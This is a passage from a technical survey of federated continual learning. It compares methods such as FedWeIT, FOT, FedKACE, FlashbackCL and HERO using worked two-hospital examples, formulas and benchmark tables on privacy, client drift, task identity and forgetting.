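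In GLFC, clients send gradients to a *proxy server*, separate from the main one, which reconstructs a distorted example of each class to help choose the best old model. The proxy first infers the label from the signs of the last layer's gradients, since for a single image only the correct class's score has a negative gradient. It shuffles the gradients so that it can't trace them to particular clients, but only after receiving them, so the protection depends on the proxy following the procedure. *No One Left Behind* adds a rule that the proxy must not pass the gradients on.

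*PIP* (2024) argues that distorting images doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks, and has clients share the average feature vector of each class instead. These averages are much smaller, at 0.03 MB compared with 16.5 MB, and harder to turn back into images. They don't guarantee privacy, though the paper concludes that they do. A class average still reveals that the client has that class, and if a hospital has only one patient with a disease, the average for that disease is that patient's feature vector.

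TRPE's proxy server receives average feature vectors and estimates the number of new classes by clustering them. This can fail for rare diseases, because a cluster needs at least three averages and each client sends only one per class. A disease found at only one or two hospitals therefore can't form its own cluster.

A task-incremental method could disclose less than a class-incremental one. Each head compares only the classes of one task, so a hospital could keep its heads local and share only the backbone. Backbone updates can also leak information, but the server would not need a list of the hospital's diseases. A stronger argument than privacy for class-incremental learning is that nobody knows the task identity for many patients.

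### Answering only from a hospital's own classes

Even without the task identity, a hospital has a list of the diseases it has seen. It could restrict the model's answers to this list, which is longer than one task's label set but shorter than the federation's.

After step 2, North has met pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19, while the federation has met all six diseases. Suppose that an image from a pneumonia patient at North gets these scores:

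| Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Influenza | COVID-19 | Sarcoidosis | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

When the model chooses among all six diseases, it wrongly predicts sarcoidosis. When it is restricted to North's list or given the identity of task 1, it predicts pneumonia. Like providing the task identity, shortening the list can't make a given model less accurate, as long as the true disease stays on the list.

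The next patient may have influenza, though, which isn't on North's list. The restricted model will then always be wrong, although South has taught the shared model the disease. Let $q$ be the share of patients whose disease is missing from the list, $a_{\text{own}}$ the restricted model's accuracy on the listed diseases, and $a_{\text{all}}$ the unrestricted model's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for both kinds of patients. The restriction helps overall if

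$$(1-q)\,a_{\text{own}} > a_{\text{all}}$$

If restricting predictions to a hospital's listed diseases raises accuracy on those diseases from 60% to 75%, it helps overall only while fewer than 20% of patients have an unlisted disease. The restriction suits a clinic that always treats the same conditions. In an epidemic it would remove the main benefit of the federation, which is that a hospital can recognise a disease it has not yet treated.

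*Knowledge-Aware Evolution for Task-Free Streaming Federated Continual Learning with Arbitrary Class Overlap* (Tan and Liu, 2026) introduces a method called FedKACE. All clients have the same head with one output per class, so their units match, but each client activates only the outputs for classes it has seen so far. There are no task identifiers, and a class can return in later data.

Each client also chooses between two models. The *local model* is the one it has just trained, starting from the last global model, and the *global model* is the server's average. Tan and Liu expect the local model to be better early on and the global model to be better later, once the clients have met more similar sets of classes. A client therefore starts with the local model and checks the global one on a small store of its own past examples. It computes

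$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{accuracy} - \text{average probability of the correct class})$$

and switches permanently to the global model when the gap has shrunk for two rounds in a row. If accuracy is 60%, 64% and 66% in three rounds and the average probability is 0.45, 0.52 and 0.57, the gap goes from 0.15 to 0.12 to 0.09, and the client switches. The rule can also fire for the wrong reason. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while the average probability falls only from 0.45 to 0.40, the gap shrinks to 0.10 although the model has become worse.

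Their experiments used ten clients, 100 rounds and 100 classes. Each client put the classes in its own random order and trained on five at a time. In one version it kept the same five for five rounds before moving on. In another it moved to the next five every round and started again from the beginning after 20 rounds. The accuracies below are averages over all rounds on CIFAR-100, always on the classes that the client had met so far:

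| Accuracy (%) | Same classes for five rounds | Different classes every round |
|---|---|---|
| Clients train alone | 18.8 | 13.2 |
| Always the global model | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| Always the local model | 24.2 | 16.8 |
| Switching once | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| New model trained on all the client's data so far | 51.5 | 35.2 |

Switching beat the better of the two fixed choices by 2.4 and 1.1 points, and by less than a point on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. These gains are small compared with the gap to the last row. Of the two fixed choices, the local model did better when the classes stayed the same for a while, and the global model did better when they kept changing.

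A client in the second column has seen all 100 classes by round 20, after which the restriction no longer excludes any. A client in the first column doesn't see them all until round 96. Averaged over all rounds, the model chooses among 52.5 classes in the first column and 90.5 in the second, which probably explains part of the second column's lower accuracy.

Other papers also test each client on its own history but define the test differently. In *When Generator Replay Degrades*, each client is tested only on the tasks it has met, but its model must choose among the classes of every task any client has met. After step 2, North's model would choose among three diseases under Tan and Liu's protocol and among six under this one. North's history in this protocol also consists of whole tasks, so its test would presumably include influenza. Accuracies from the two protocols aren't comparable,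 even for the same model and hospital.

Neither protocol measures how well North's model recognises diseases that have appeared only in South's data. That requires a test on all the federation's classes, and the results can be quite different. Nguyen and colleagues report a notable gap between local and global test accuracy for existing methods when clients learn different tasks.

Forgetting is also harder to measure, because the usual formula needs separate tasks. Tan and Liu therefore report *regret*, which is how far a method's accuracy falls below that of a new model trained on all the client's data so far. For switching in the first column, this is 51.5 − 26.6 = 24.9 points. Regret includes every cause of this gap, so it can't separate forgetting from poor learning of new classes.

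### Tasks that come back

A hospital that sees influenza every winter might have the order $\pi_c = (2, 1, 2)$ in the notation above. The third step has a new step number but the same shared task and label set as the first.

Treating a repeated task as new can reduce accuracy. Wang, Liu and Li (2024), in *Traceable Federated Continual Learning*, ran GLFC on CIFAR-100 with ten clients for 50 rounds, and its accuracy was clearly lower when tasks repeated than when they didn't. In their method, TagFed, each client records the label distribution of every task and compares new data with these records. If it finds a match, it retrains the part of the network it had set aside for that task instead of using up more of the network.

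This comparison needs no shared task numbers, but it works best when tasks repeat exactly. Next winter's patients may have the same diseases in different proportions, or an additional disease, and the client then has to decide how similar two distributions must be to count as the same task. Clients still send feature maps and class scores to the server, which uses the scores to group clients with similar tasks.

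Using the round number as the task identity can count a repeated task as a new one, as happened in Tan and Liu's experiments. Both versions in the table above give each client the same 20 groups of classes, five times each. Tan and Liu gave the round number to the competing methods that need a task identity, which turned 20 label sets into 100 tasks. TagFed reached only 3.6% in the first version and 1.4% in the second, while plain federated averaging reached 6.0% and 4.4%. These scores may reflect the numbering more than how TagFed would perform with correct identities.

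GLFC's entropy test handles recurrence differently, because it depends on what the model has retained. If the global model still recognises influenza when the disease returns, the entropy stays low and the client continues as before. If the model has forgotten influenza and its predictions have become uncertain, the entropy jumps and the client mistakes a disease it first saw years ago for a new one.

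## Task-incremental learning across clients

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, know which task each scan belongs to. Their models no longer have to compare classes from different tasks, but averaging the models can still damage each hospital's model.

In a simple example, the backbone has a single feature, $h = w \cdot x$, and each scan has two independent measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. North's diagnosis depends only on $x_1$ and South's only on $x_2$, so North learns $w = (1, 0)$ and South learns $w = (0, 1)$. Averaging these weights gives $w = (0.5, 0.5)$. For half of each hospital's patients, the two measurements now cancel, so $h$ is zero and the hospital's head does no better than chance. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% at both hospitals, even though each uses its own head for its own task.

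In *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2021) use the term *inter-client interference* for the harm that one client's parameters can do to another client's learning. They trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST while it received parameters from a second client. When the second client was learning to read photographed house numbers, the digit network learned faster, and started and finished with higher accuracy, than a network that received no parameters. When the second client was learning to classify the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, the digit network did worse than the one that received no parameters.

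### FedWeIT

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, FedWeIT (federated weighted inter-client transfer), lets each client decide how much to take from the others. It doesn't produce one global model. Each client ends up with a model for its own tasks, and the tasks that clients learn at the same step may be unrelated. For its task $t$, client $c$ uses the parameters

$$\theta_c^{(t)} = B_c^{(t)} \odot m_c^{(t)} + A_c^{(t)} + \sum_{i \neq c}\ \sum_{j < t} \alpha_{i,j}^{(t)} A_i^{(j)}$$

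The base parameters $B_c$ hold general knowledge and start each round from the average over all clients. The mask $m_c^{(t)}$ has one number for each output unit of each layer, and $\odot$ multiplies a unit's weights by its number. Many of these numbers are zero, which lets the client switch off the parts of the shared knowledge that don't suit the task. The task parameters $A_c^{(t)}$ add what the base lacks, and only 2–3% of them are nonzero. The last term adds the task parameters of other clients, each multiplied by a learned weight $\alpha$.

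Suppose a single connection has a base value of 0.8, a mask of 0.5 and a client's own task parameter of 0.1. Two other clients' task parameters for this connection are 0.3 and −0.2, and the client has learned to weight them by 0.4 and 0.1. The connection's value is then (0.8 × 0.5) + 0.1 + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.1 × −0.2) = 0.60.

The client learns all of these parts together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\theta_c^{(t)}; \mathcal{T}_c^{(t)}\big) + \lambda_1\, \Omega\big(m_c^{(t)}, A_c^{(1:t)}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \big\lVert \Delta B_c^{(t)} \odot m_c^{(i)} + \Delta A_c^{(i)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

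The first term is the loss on the current task's data. The second, $\Omega$, adds up the absolute values of the mask and task parameters, which pushes most of them to zero. The third protects old tasks by penalizing changes to their connections. If the base value in the example rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and an old task has a mask of 0.5, that task's connection would rise by 0.1. The penalty is zero if the task's own parameter falls by 0.1 to compensate. Without this term, average accuracy in one of the paper's experiments fell from 84.4% to 56.8%.

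Communication follows a fixed schedule for each task:

1. At the start, the server sends each client a random sample of the task parameters that other clients have uploaded so far.
2. In every round, the server sends the global parameters, and the client copies their nonzero values into its base.
3. The client trains on its own data and returns the masked base $B_c \odot m_c$, which is about 30% of the size of a full network. The server averages these into the next global parameters.
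4. At the end, the client uploads its new task parameters, once.

With five clients, a network of three million weights and 20 rounds per task, federated averaging would upload 1.22 GB per task, while FedWeIT uploads 0.37 GB. FedWeIT reduces downloads only from 1.22 to 1.08 GB, probably because clients keep different units, which makes their average much less sparse. It also weakens privacy, because clients receive other clients' task parameters individually, whereas in federated averaging they see only the combined model.

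### When federation pays

Yoon and colleagues built two benchmarks. For *NonIID-50*, they cut eight image datasets into 50 tasks of about five classes and gave ten tasks to each of five clients, with no task going to two clients. In *Overlapped-CIFAR-100*, the tasks are the dataset's 20 broad categories. Each client draws ten of them, so two clients have five tasks in common on average, but with different images. A small convolutional network learned each task for 20 rounds. The accuracies below are averages over each client's own tasks, with the task identity given:

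| Accuracy (%) | NonIID-50, 5 clients | Overlapped-CIFAR-100, 5 clients | Overlapped-CIFAR-100, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, each client alone | 74.2 | 44.3 | |
| EWC, federated | 68.3 | 41.5 | |
| APD, each client alone | 81.4 | 50.8 | |
| APD, federated | 81.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 |
| **FedWeIT** | 84.1 | 55.2 | 39.6 |
| Separate network per task | 85.8 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

APD is an earlier method that splits a single learner's weights into a shared part and sparse task parameters, as FedWeIT does. The federated versions of EWC and APD use FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each client's model close to the global one.

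Federation lowered EWC's accuracy by 5.9 points when the clients had no tasks in common and by 2.7 points when their tasks overlapped. It made almost no difference to APD, whose task parameters protect it from the effects of averaging, when the clients had no tasks in common, and added 1.4 points when their tasks overlapped. FedWeIT beat APD without federation by 2.7 and 4.3 points in the two settings, and its forgetting was 0.00 and 0.01 on a scale where 1 is total loss. Most of the ten-point gap between FedWeIT and EWC without federation therefore comes from giving each task its own parameters, and the gain from federation is much smaller.

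On NonIID-50, FedWeIT reached 77.9% when clients exchanged only task parameters and 79.2% when they exchanged only base parameters, both below the 81.4% of APD, whose clients exchange nothing. The learned weights suggest that the full method gives more weight to parameters from related tasks. A client learning MNIST digits gave the most weight to parameters from traffic signs and house numbers, and one learning a CIFAR-100 task relied on other CIFAR-100 tasks, although those had different classes.

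With five clients, FedWeIT still didn't beat separate networks, which are the fair baseline when the task is known. It came within two points while using 78 MB for all five clients on NonIID-50, compared with 610 MB for the fifty separate networks. Some of the gap comes from the penalty that makes the parameters sparse. Without it, FedWeIT reached 87.1%, above the separate networks, but needed 354 MB.

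With 100 clients the order reverses, and FedWeIT beats separate networks by 6.6 points. Each CIFAR-100 task has 3,000 images, including validation and test images, so an even split gives each client 600 with five clients but only 30 with 100. Separate networks lost 24.2 points as the data became scarcer, and FedWeIT lost 15.6. Federated APD also shares knowledge among a client's own tasks but averages indiscriminately across clients. It did no better than separate networks, so most of FedWeIT's advantage here probably comes from selective sharing between clients.

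A federation with known tasks therefore helps when each client has little data per task and other clients have learned something related. A large hospital with thousands of scans per disease may do better with its own networks, while a small clinic would probably gain from joining. As mentioned earlier, FedWeIT did worse than Ramesh and Chaudhari's small separate networks on the same 20 categories. This is partly because each FedWeIT client had a fifth of the images in each category, while their networks trained on all of them.

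The same trade-off appears in fine-tuning large pretrained models. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) reports that a single shared model often underperforms when clients have different tasks, while clients that train alone usually have too little data. To address both problems, its method trains a federated model and a local one, then merges them using client-specific weights.

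### One global model for known tasks

Other task-incremental methods keep a single global model and have all clients learn the same task at the same time. This removes interference between unrelated tasks, though label skew remains.

*Federated Orthogonal Training* (2023) introduces a method, FOT, that restricts the directions in which the global model can change. If a layer has weights $W$ and an old input $x$, an update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W x = 0$ leaves its response unchanged:

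$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = W x$$

After each task, clients send the server randomly weighted sums of their layers' inputs. A protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the total, from which it computes the main directions of those inputs. During later tasks, the server removes from each averaged update the part that acts along those directions.

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, where each client held at most two of a task's classes, FOT reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for plain federated averaging. Gradient projection memory, in which each client computes protected directions from its own data, reached only 34.2%. A client with two classes protects directions that don't represent the whole task, so a method that helps a single learner can reduce accuracy in a federation.

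A newer method, FedQCL, uses replay. Shah, Somireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem*, give each client a store of 500 images and a number $Q_k$ for each old task $k$. In every round the client updates

$$Q_k \leftarrow \max\big(Q_k + \text{increase in loss on task } k - \delta,\ 0\big),$$

where the increase is measured from the model as it stood before the current task, and $\delta$ is the increase the client tolerates. During training, the stored images of task $k$ count in proportion to $Q_k$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the loss stays 0.3 above its old level, $Q_k$ grows by 0.2 each round, so the pull back towards the old task gets stronger until the loss comes down.

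With five clients and CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes, FedQCL reached 54.5% accuracy. DER++, which replays stored images along with the model's earlier outputs for them, reached 51.0%, FOT 41.2% and plain federated averaging 29.1%. FOT had the least forgetting, 0.01 compared with 0.05 for FedQCL, but its accuracy was 13 points lower. Shah and colleagues attribute this to FOT's protected directions, which leave too little freedom to learn new tasks. Because low forgetting is easy to reach when the task identity is known, accuracy is the more informative measure here.

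The main comparisons in both papers don't include clients that train alone or a separate network for each task, so they rank federated methods against one another but can't show whether federation helped.

### The same models without the identity

FedWeIT requires a known task identity at inference time, as *FlashbackCL* (2026) notes. A client that has learned ten tasks has ten masks, ten sets of task parameters, ten weightings of other clients' parameters and 50 output units, five for each task. The task identity determines which of these the client uses. Without it, the client has ten different networks to choose from, and its training never compares their scores.

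Knowing the task identity helps a client only on tasks it has learned itself. If a patient at North has influenza, which only South has studied, North may have downloaded South's task parameters, but it has no mask or weighting for that task because clients learn those from their own data.

In *TARGET*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) nevertheless ran FedWeIT as a class-incremental method on CIFAR-100. With classes evenly mixed across clients, it reached 28.5% accuracy with five tasks and 20.4% with ten. A model with no protection against forgetting reached 16.1% and 7.8%, and a federated version of Learning without Forgetting reached 30.6% and 23.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 55.2% above, because the tasks, the network and the amount of data per client all differ. A direct comparison would have to score the same trained models in both the task-incremental and class-incremental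 settings.

Papers that report both "task-incremental" and "class-incremental" results don't always test both settings as defined here. *Variational Bayes for Federated Continual Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports both for one method, but its task-incremental sequences are whole datasets, such as CIFAR-10 followed by CIFAR-100, and the model predicts among all the classes seen so far. Both tests are therefore class-incremental. *FlashbackCL* likewise lists GLFC as task-incremental, although GLFC was designed to choose among all classes.

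Cha, Chen and Vikalo (2025), in *FedProTIP*, do provide paired tests. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and measured each method with and without the task identity at test time. Here are the results for an image network trained from scratch and for a pretrained vision transformer:

| Accuracy (%) | From scratch, with identity | From scratch, without | Pretrained, with identity | Pretrained, without |
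|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 36.9 | 11.0 | 95.2 | 67.2 |
| FOT | 67.1 | 22.2 | 96.5 | 72.3 |
| TARGET | 71.9 | 23.1 | 98.3 | 81.5 |
| LANDER | 73.7 | 29.4 | 96.1 | 61.4 |
| FedProTIP, no task inference | 68.8 | 24.8 | 98.4 | 79.9 |

TARGET and LANDER replay generated images. Like FOT, FedProTIP restricts updates along directions important to earlier tasks, but each client applies the restriction during its own training. The full FedProTIP method also infers the task from the input. A later section covers this step, and the table leaves it out.

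When trained from scratch, every method scored 25 to 49 points lower without the task identity than with it. FOT, which was designed and first tested with the task identity given, fell from 67.1% to 22.2%. With the pretrained network and the task identity, even plain federated averaging scored 95.2%, so the five methods were within 3.2 points of each other. Without the task identity, the gap grew to 20.1 points, and LANDER dropped from just above federated averaging to below it.

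The reversal was starker with a third network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. LGA, the method from *No One Left Behind*, scored 85.0% when given the task identity, close to the best result of 86.3%. Without the task identity, it scored 14.4%, slightly below federated averaging at 15.4%. A good task-incremental score is therefore weak evidence of how a method will rank when the task is hidden.

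Even when the task identity is known, federated averaging without protection against forgetting is sensitive to batch size. Raising the batch size from 32 to 128 images increased its accuracy from 24.8% to 53.7% on the ResNet-18, while FOT stayed between 81.6% and 83.4%. FOT's lead therefore fell from 58.6 points to 28.0.

The large gaps between scores with and without the task identity depend on the tasks having disjoint label sets. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On ten ImageNet-R tasks with different classes, FedProTIP without task inference scored 61.7% with the identity and 35.6% without it. On DomainNet, where six visual styles share the same 345 classes, it scored 28.8% with the identity and 28.9% without it. The score with the identity can be lower because the two versions probably use different heads, one for each style with the identity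 and a single shared head without it.

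## Class-incremental learning across clients

In class-incremental learning, a model must distinguish classes from different tasks without being told the task, but a single learner never sees those classes together. In a federation, classes that arrive at the same time can also be held by different clients, so the same problem arises even without sequential learning.

### Four points at two hospitals

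The four-point example of Lesort and colleagues shows this with almost no change. North holds the points (−1, 1) from class A and (1, 1) from class B, and South holds (0, −2) from C and (−3, −2) from D. Both hospitals train at the same time, and each learns only the weight vectors of its own two classes. North learns (−1, 0) for A and (1, 0) for B, and South learns (1, 2) for C and (−1, 3) for D. Each hospital can tell its own two points apart.

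The server then builds a head from all four vectors. These are the same vectors the single learner had after its two tasks, so the scores are the same and the shared model misclassifies all four points. Averaging the full heads gives the same predictions if both hospitals start with every vector at zero and change only their own, because the average halves every vector, and halving all the scores doesn't change which is highest.

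*Federated Learning* (2021) uses the term *one-shot averaging* for the extreme case of FedAvg in which models are combined only once, after the clients have finished training. At the other extreme, clients communicate after every step, and the result is quite different.

### One step per round

Suppose that every client takes part in every round and makes a single gradient step on all of its $n_k$ examples. It returns $w - \eta\, g_k(w)$, where $g_k$ is the average gradient over its own examples. With $n$ examples in the whole federation, the server's weighted average is

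$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\big(w - \eta\, g_k(w)\big) = w - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k(w) = w - \eta\, g(w)$$

Multiplying a client's average gradient by $n_k$ turns it back into a sum over examples, so $g$ is the average gradient over all clients' data. The round therefore equals one step of gradient descent on the pooled data, as *Comparative assessment of federated and centralized machine learning* (2022) also reports.

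In the four-point example, suppose all the vectors start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and each hospital trains all four outputs, including those for classes it doesn't have. For class A's vector, North's gradient is (0.5, −0.25) and South's is (−0.375, −0.5). Their average is (0.0625, −0.375), which is also the gradient over the four pooled points. South has no examples of A, but its gradient moves A's vector away from South's points, a change North could not have computed.

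After one round, the shared model classifies three points correctly and scores C and D equally on the fourth, (0, −2). After two rounds, it classifies all four correctly.

Frequent communication helps here only because each hospital trains all the outputs, so its loss compares its own classes with the other hospital's. If each hospital had kept the other's outputs switched off, as in the one-shot version, no gradient would have compared A with D, and even communicating after every step would have led to the same wrong answers.

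Practical federations don't meet the conditions for the equality. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) lists three separate ways in which FedAvg differs from gradient descent: only some clients take part in each round, they use small batches, and they take several steps before communicating with the server. Removing all three differences restores gradient descent on the pooled data, but *Federated Item Response Models* (2025) points out that training then takes many more rounds.

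### Many local steps make clients drift apart

Between rounds, each client's model moves towards whatever suits that client's own data, which is called *client drift*. A model with a single parameter $w$ can show the harm. Let North's loss be $2w^2$ and South's $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-10)^2$, with the same number of patients at each. North's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and South's at $w=10$. The loss on the pooled data is lowest at $w=2$, which is closer to North's minimum because North's loss rises more steeply.

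With a learning rate of 0.1, FedAvg settles at a value that depends on how many steps the hospitals make per round:

| Local steps per round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value where training settles | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

With one local step, the result is correct. With 50, each hospital has practically reached its own optimum before the server averages, so the result is the midpoint of 0 and 10. More rounds don't correct this, because the model has already settled. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 helps, bringing the result with five local steps from 3.1 to 2.1. This fits a result that *Federated Learning* cites, that FedAvg can reach the pooled optimum for smooth, strongly convex losses like these two, asymptotically as fast as centralised training. In the example, that requires a learning rate that shrinks over time.

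Other remedies change the local training. FedProx adds the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w - w_{\text{global}})^2$ to each client's loss. If both hospitals fully minimise their penalised losses in every round, setting $\mu = 4$ lowers the final value from 5.0 to 2.9. SCAFFOLD, which *FlashbackCL* describes alongside FedProx, estimates each client's drift and subtracts it from the updates.

In a classifier, much of the drift comes from the absent-class gradient described earlier, because a client without class $k$ lowers the score of $k$ at every step. Wang and colleagues describe a remedy by Legate and colleagues, who reweight the softmax at each client by the client's class proportions, so that training lowers the scores of absent classes less. If the reweighting removed absent classes from the softmax entirely, the result would be the one-shot version of the two-hospital example, in which no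 client compares A with D. Stronger reweighting therefore reduces drift at the risk of missing comparisons between classes, and the best strength probably depends on how much the clients' classes overlap.

### What averaging cannot restore

Suppose now that A and B are old classes whose data are gone everywhere, while North has patients with C and South has equally many with D. To keep the arithmetic short, let the head consist only of the constants that it adds to each class's score, all starting at zero, so that each class has a probability of 0.25. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores as follows:

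| Change in score | A (old) | B (old) | C (North) | D (South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's step | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| South's step | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

North lowers D and South raises it by more, so averaging gives the same result as a single learner trained on all the current patients. Every client lowers A and B, so averaging does not cancel the change.

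*FlashbackCL* expresses the distinction as a sum. Let $L_i^{(t)}$ be a model's loss on client $i$'s data in round $t$, $\bar L^{(t)}$ the average of this over all clients in the same round, and $\bar L$ the average over all clients and all rounds. Then

$$L_i^{(t)} - \bar L = \underbrace{\big(L_i^{(t)} - \bar L^{(t)}\big)}_{\text{difference between clients}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar L^{(t)} - \bar L\big)}_{\text{change over time}}$$

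Taking one step per round makes the federation minimise $\bar L^{(t)}$, which fully handles the differences between clients but not the change over time. At best, then, a federation behaves like a single learner trained on all the current data, task by task, and it forgets earlier tasks as that learner would.

The change in the training data over time can shrink only if old classes stay in that data somewhere. A client might have stored or generated examples of them, the server might have its own dataset, or some hospitals might still be treating diseases that others saw last year.

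### Measuring the two losses separately

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Spatial-Temporal Data Heterogeneity for Federated Continual Learning via Tail Anchor*, call the two kinds of loss spatial and temporal forgetting. They argue that the two interact because clients start each new task from the averaged model. If averaging has already damaged that model, the next task damages it further.

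*Spatial retention* and *temporal retention* are both ratios of two accuracies, averaged over clients. Spatial retention divides the global model's accuracy on a client's current task by the accuracy of the client's own model on that task. Temporal retention divides the current accuracy of the client's model on its first task by its accuracy on that task immediately after learning it.

Suppose a hospital's own model scores 90% on its first task, the averaged model scores 60% on it, and the score on that task falls to 30% after the hospital trains on a second task. Spatial retention after the first task is 60/90, or 67%, and temporal retention is 30/90, or 33%. Temporal retention counts the whole 60-point loss as forgetting over time, although half of it came from averaging, so the two ratios don't separate the two sources of loss. They also don't measure absolute accuracy, since a method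 whose local and global models both score 20% has a spatial retention of 100%.

Their experiments used five clients, each with five tasks of eight classes. On CIFAR-100, each client had 15 classes that no other client had, and 25 classes were common to all. On ImageNet-R, the clients had no classes in common. The table gives the averaged model's accuracy on the clients' own test data, after the first task and after the fifth:

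| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, task 1 | CIFAR-100, task 5 | ImageNet-R, task 1 | ImageNet-R, task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 43.9 | 61.2 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| FedL2P (pretrained network with trainable prompts) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 26.5 |
| FedViT (pretrained network, only the head learns) | 70.2 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| GLFC | 82.0 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| FedTA | 96.1 | 89.4 | 81.5 | 85.0 |

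The paper proposes FedTA, which keeps the pretrained backbone frozen and adds trained vectors to its output. These vectors hold the features of each class near a fixed position.

After the first task, no client has earlier tasks to forget, so the task 1 columns show only the damage from combining clients. This damage can be severe, as the clients' own FedL2P models reached about 90%, but the averaged model stayed below 30% on CIFAR-100 after every task. Some of this drop is probably not forgetting, because a client's own model has in effect learned to choose among its eight current classes, while the averaged model also has to rule out the other clients' classes. FedTA kept both kinds of retention at about 98%, while most other methods did very badly on temporal retention.

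*FlashbackCL* divides training into phases with different data and tests the global model on each phase's held-out data twice, once when the phase ends and again when a later phase ends. The difference between the two results is the *temporal forgetting* for that phase.

The paper was a response to a weakness in Flashback, an earlier method against forgetting between clients. Flashback keeps a running count of the examples of each class on which participating clients have trained, and uses the count to estimate how much the global model knows about the class. During local training the client's model has to stay close to the global model's outputs, and class $c$ counts in this comparison with the weight

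$$\frac{\mu^c}{\nu^c + \mu^c},$$

where $\mu^c$ is the global count and $\nu^c$ the client's own. Because the global count never goes down, it goes stale. If it stands at 900 for a class that has been absent for 40 rounds, and a client now has 100 new examples, the global model still gets a weight of 0.9, even if it has forgotten most of what it knew about the class. *FlashbackCL* multiplies the counts by 0.97 in each round. After 40 rounds the 900 has shrunk to 266 and the weight to 0.73.

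The main experiment split CIFAR-10 among 50 strongly skewed clients, of which ten took part in each round. Training went through five phases of 40 rounds, each with two of the ten classes. The paper calls this domain-incremental because the list of ten classes is fixed from the start. In this report's terms it is class-incremental, since each phase brings new classes and the model has to choose among all ten without being told the phase. With abrupt changes between phases, the final accuracies were:

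| Accuracy (%) | With a public dataset on the server | Without |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Flashback | 51.9 | 15.9 |
| FlashbackCL | 56.6 | 39.0 |

The public dataset is a random 2.5% of the training images (1,250 images) and contains all ten classes throughout. Flashback uses it on the server after each averaging step, so the server still has examples of the old classes. Without this dataset, Flashback was no better than plain FedAvg, while FlashbackCL kept 39.0% because its clients also store some of their own old images.

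The evidence that stale counts were the main problem is weaker. In tests on CIFAR-100, the versions of FlashbackCL without stored images did worse than the original Flashback, and those with stored images came within 1.2 points of the full method. One possible reason is that when a client has no examples of a class, the formula sets the global model's weight for that class to 1 for any count above zero, so shrinking the count changes nothing for the classes that have disappeared.

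FedProx is a useful comparison because it counteracts client drift but not change over time. On CIFAR-100 with five phases, it scored 4.7%, 5.6% and 3.8% under three patterns of change, while FedAvg scored 4.7%, 5.7% and 3.8%. These scores are so low that a small benefit would be hard to see. Protection against forgetting can reduce accuracy when the mix of classes is stable. In that setting, FedAvg reached 30.8%, FlashbackCL 26.5% and Flashback 23.0%.

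### HERO: setting skew and order separately

Experiments in this field usually change several things at once. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, built a benchmark that controls label skew and task-order mismatch independently. It prepares the data in three stages:

1. It shuffles the classes and divides them into disjoint tasks. CIFAR-100 becomes ten tasks of ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet ten tasks of 20.
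2. For each class in each task, it draws the share that goes to each of the $K = 20$ clients from $\mathrm{Dir}_K(\alpha\mathbf{1})$. If a client ends up with no data for a task, the generator moves a few examples to it, so every client eventually meets every task.
3. It gives each client an order in which to meet the tasks. At $\rho = 0$ all clients follow the same order, and a larger $\rho$ makes the orders differ more. Changing $\rho$ only rearranges portions of data that already exist.

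The distance between two task orders is the share of task pairs that they put in opposite order. In the earlier example, North's order was 1, 2, 3 and South's was 2, 3, 1. Two of the three pairs are reversed (1 and 2, 1 and 3), so the distance is two thirds. Unrelated orders have an average distance of 50%. The distance between the clients' orders was 49% at $\rho = 1$, so they were nearly unrelated, and 25% at $\rho = 0.5$.

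In each round, every method trains the same clients on the same saved data, so no method can benefit from a lucky split. Five of the 20 clients train in each round, for five passes over their data. Each stage, in which a client works on one task, lasts 40 rounds. The results are averages over five random seeds.

Let $f_{k,t}$ be client $k$'s final accuracy on its test images from task $t$, and $b_{k,t}$ the highest accuracy it reached on them after any stage since it met the task. Over $K$ clients and $T$ tasks, two of HERO's three measures are

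$$\text{AFA} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k,t} f_{k,t}, \qquad \text{AF} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k,t}\big(b_{k,t} - f_{k,t}\big)$$

AFA is the final average accuracy and AF is the average forgetting. AF includes each client's last task, for which forgetting is always zero, unlike the formula of Chaudhry and colleagues. B10 is the final accuracy of the weakest tenth of clients, here two of the 20. In the final test, the model chooses among all classes. Tests after earlier stages use only the classes the client has seen so far.

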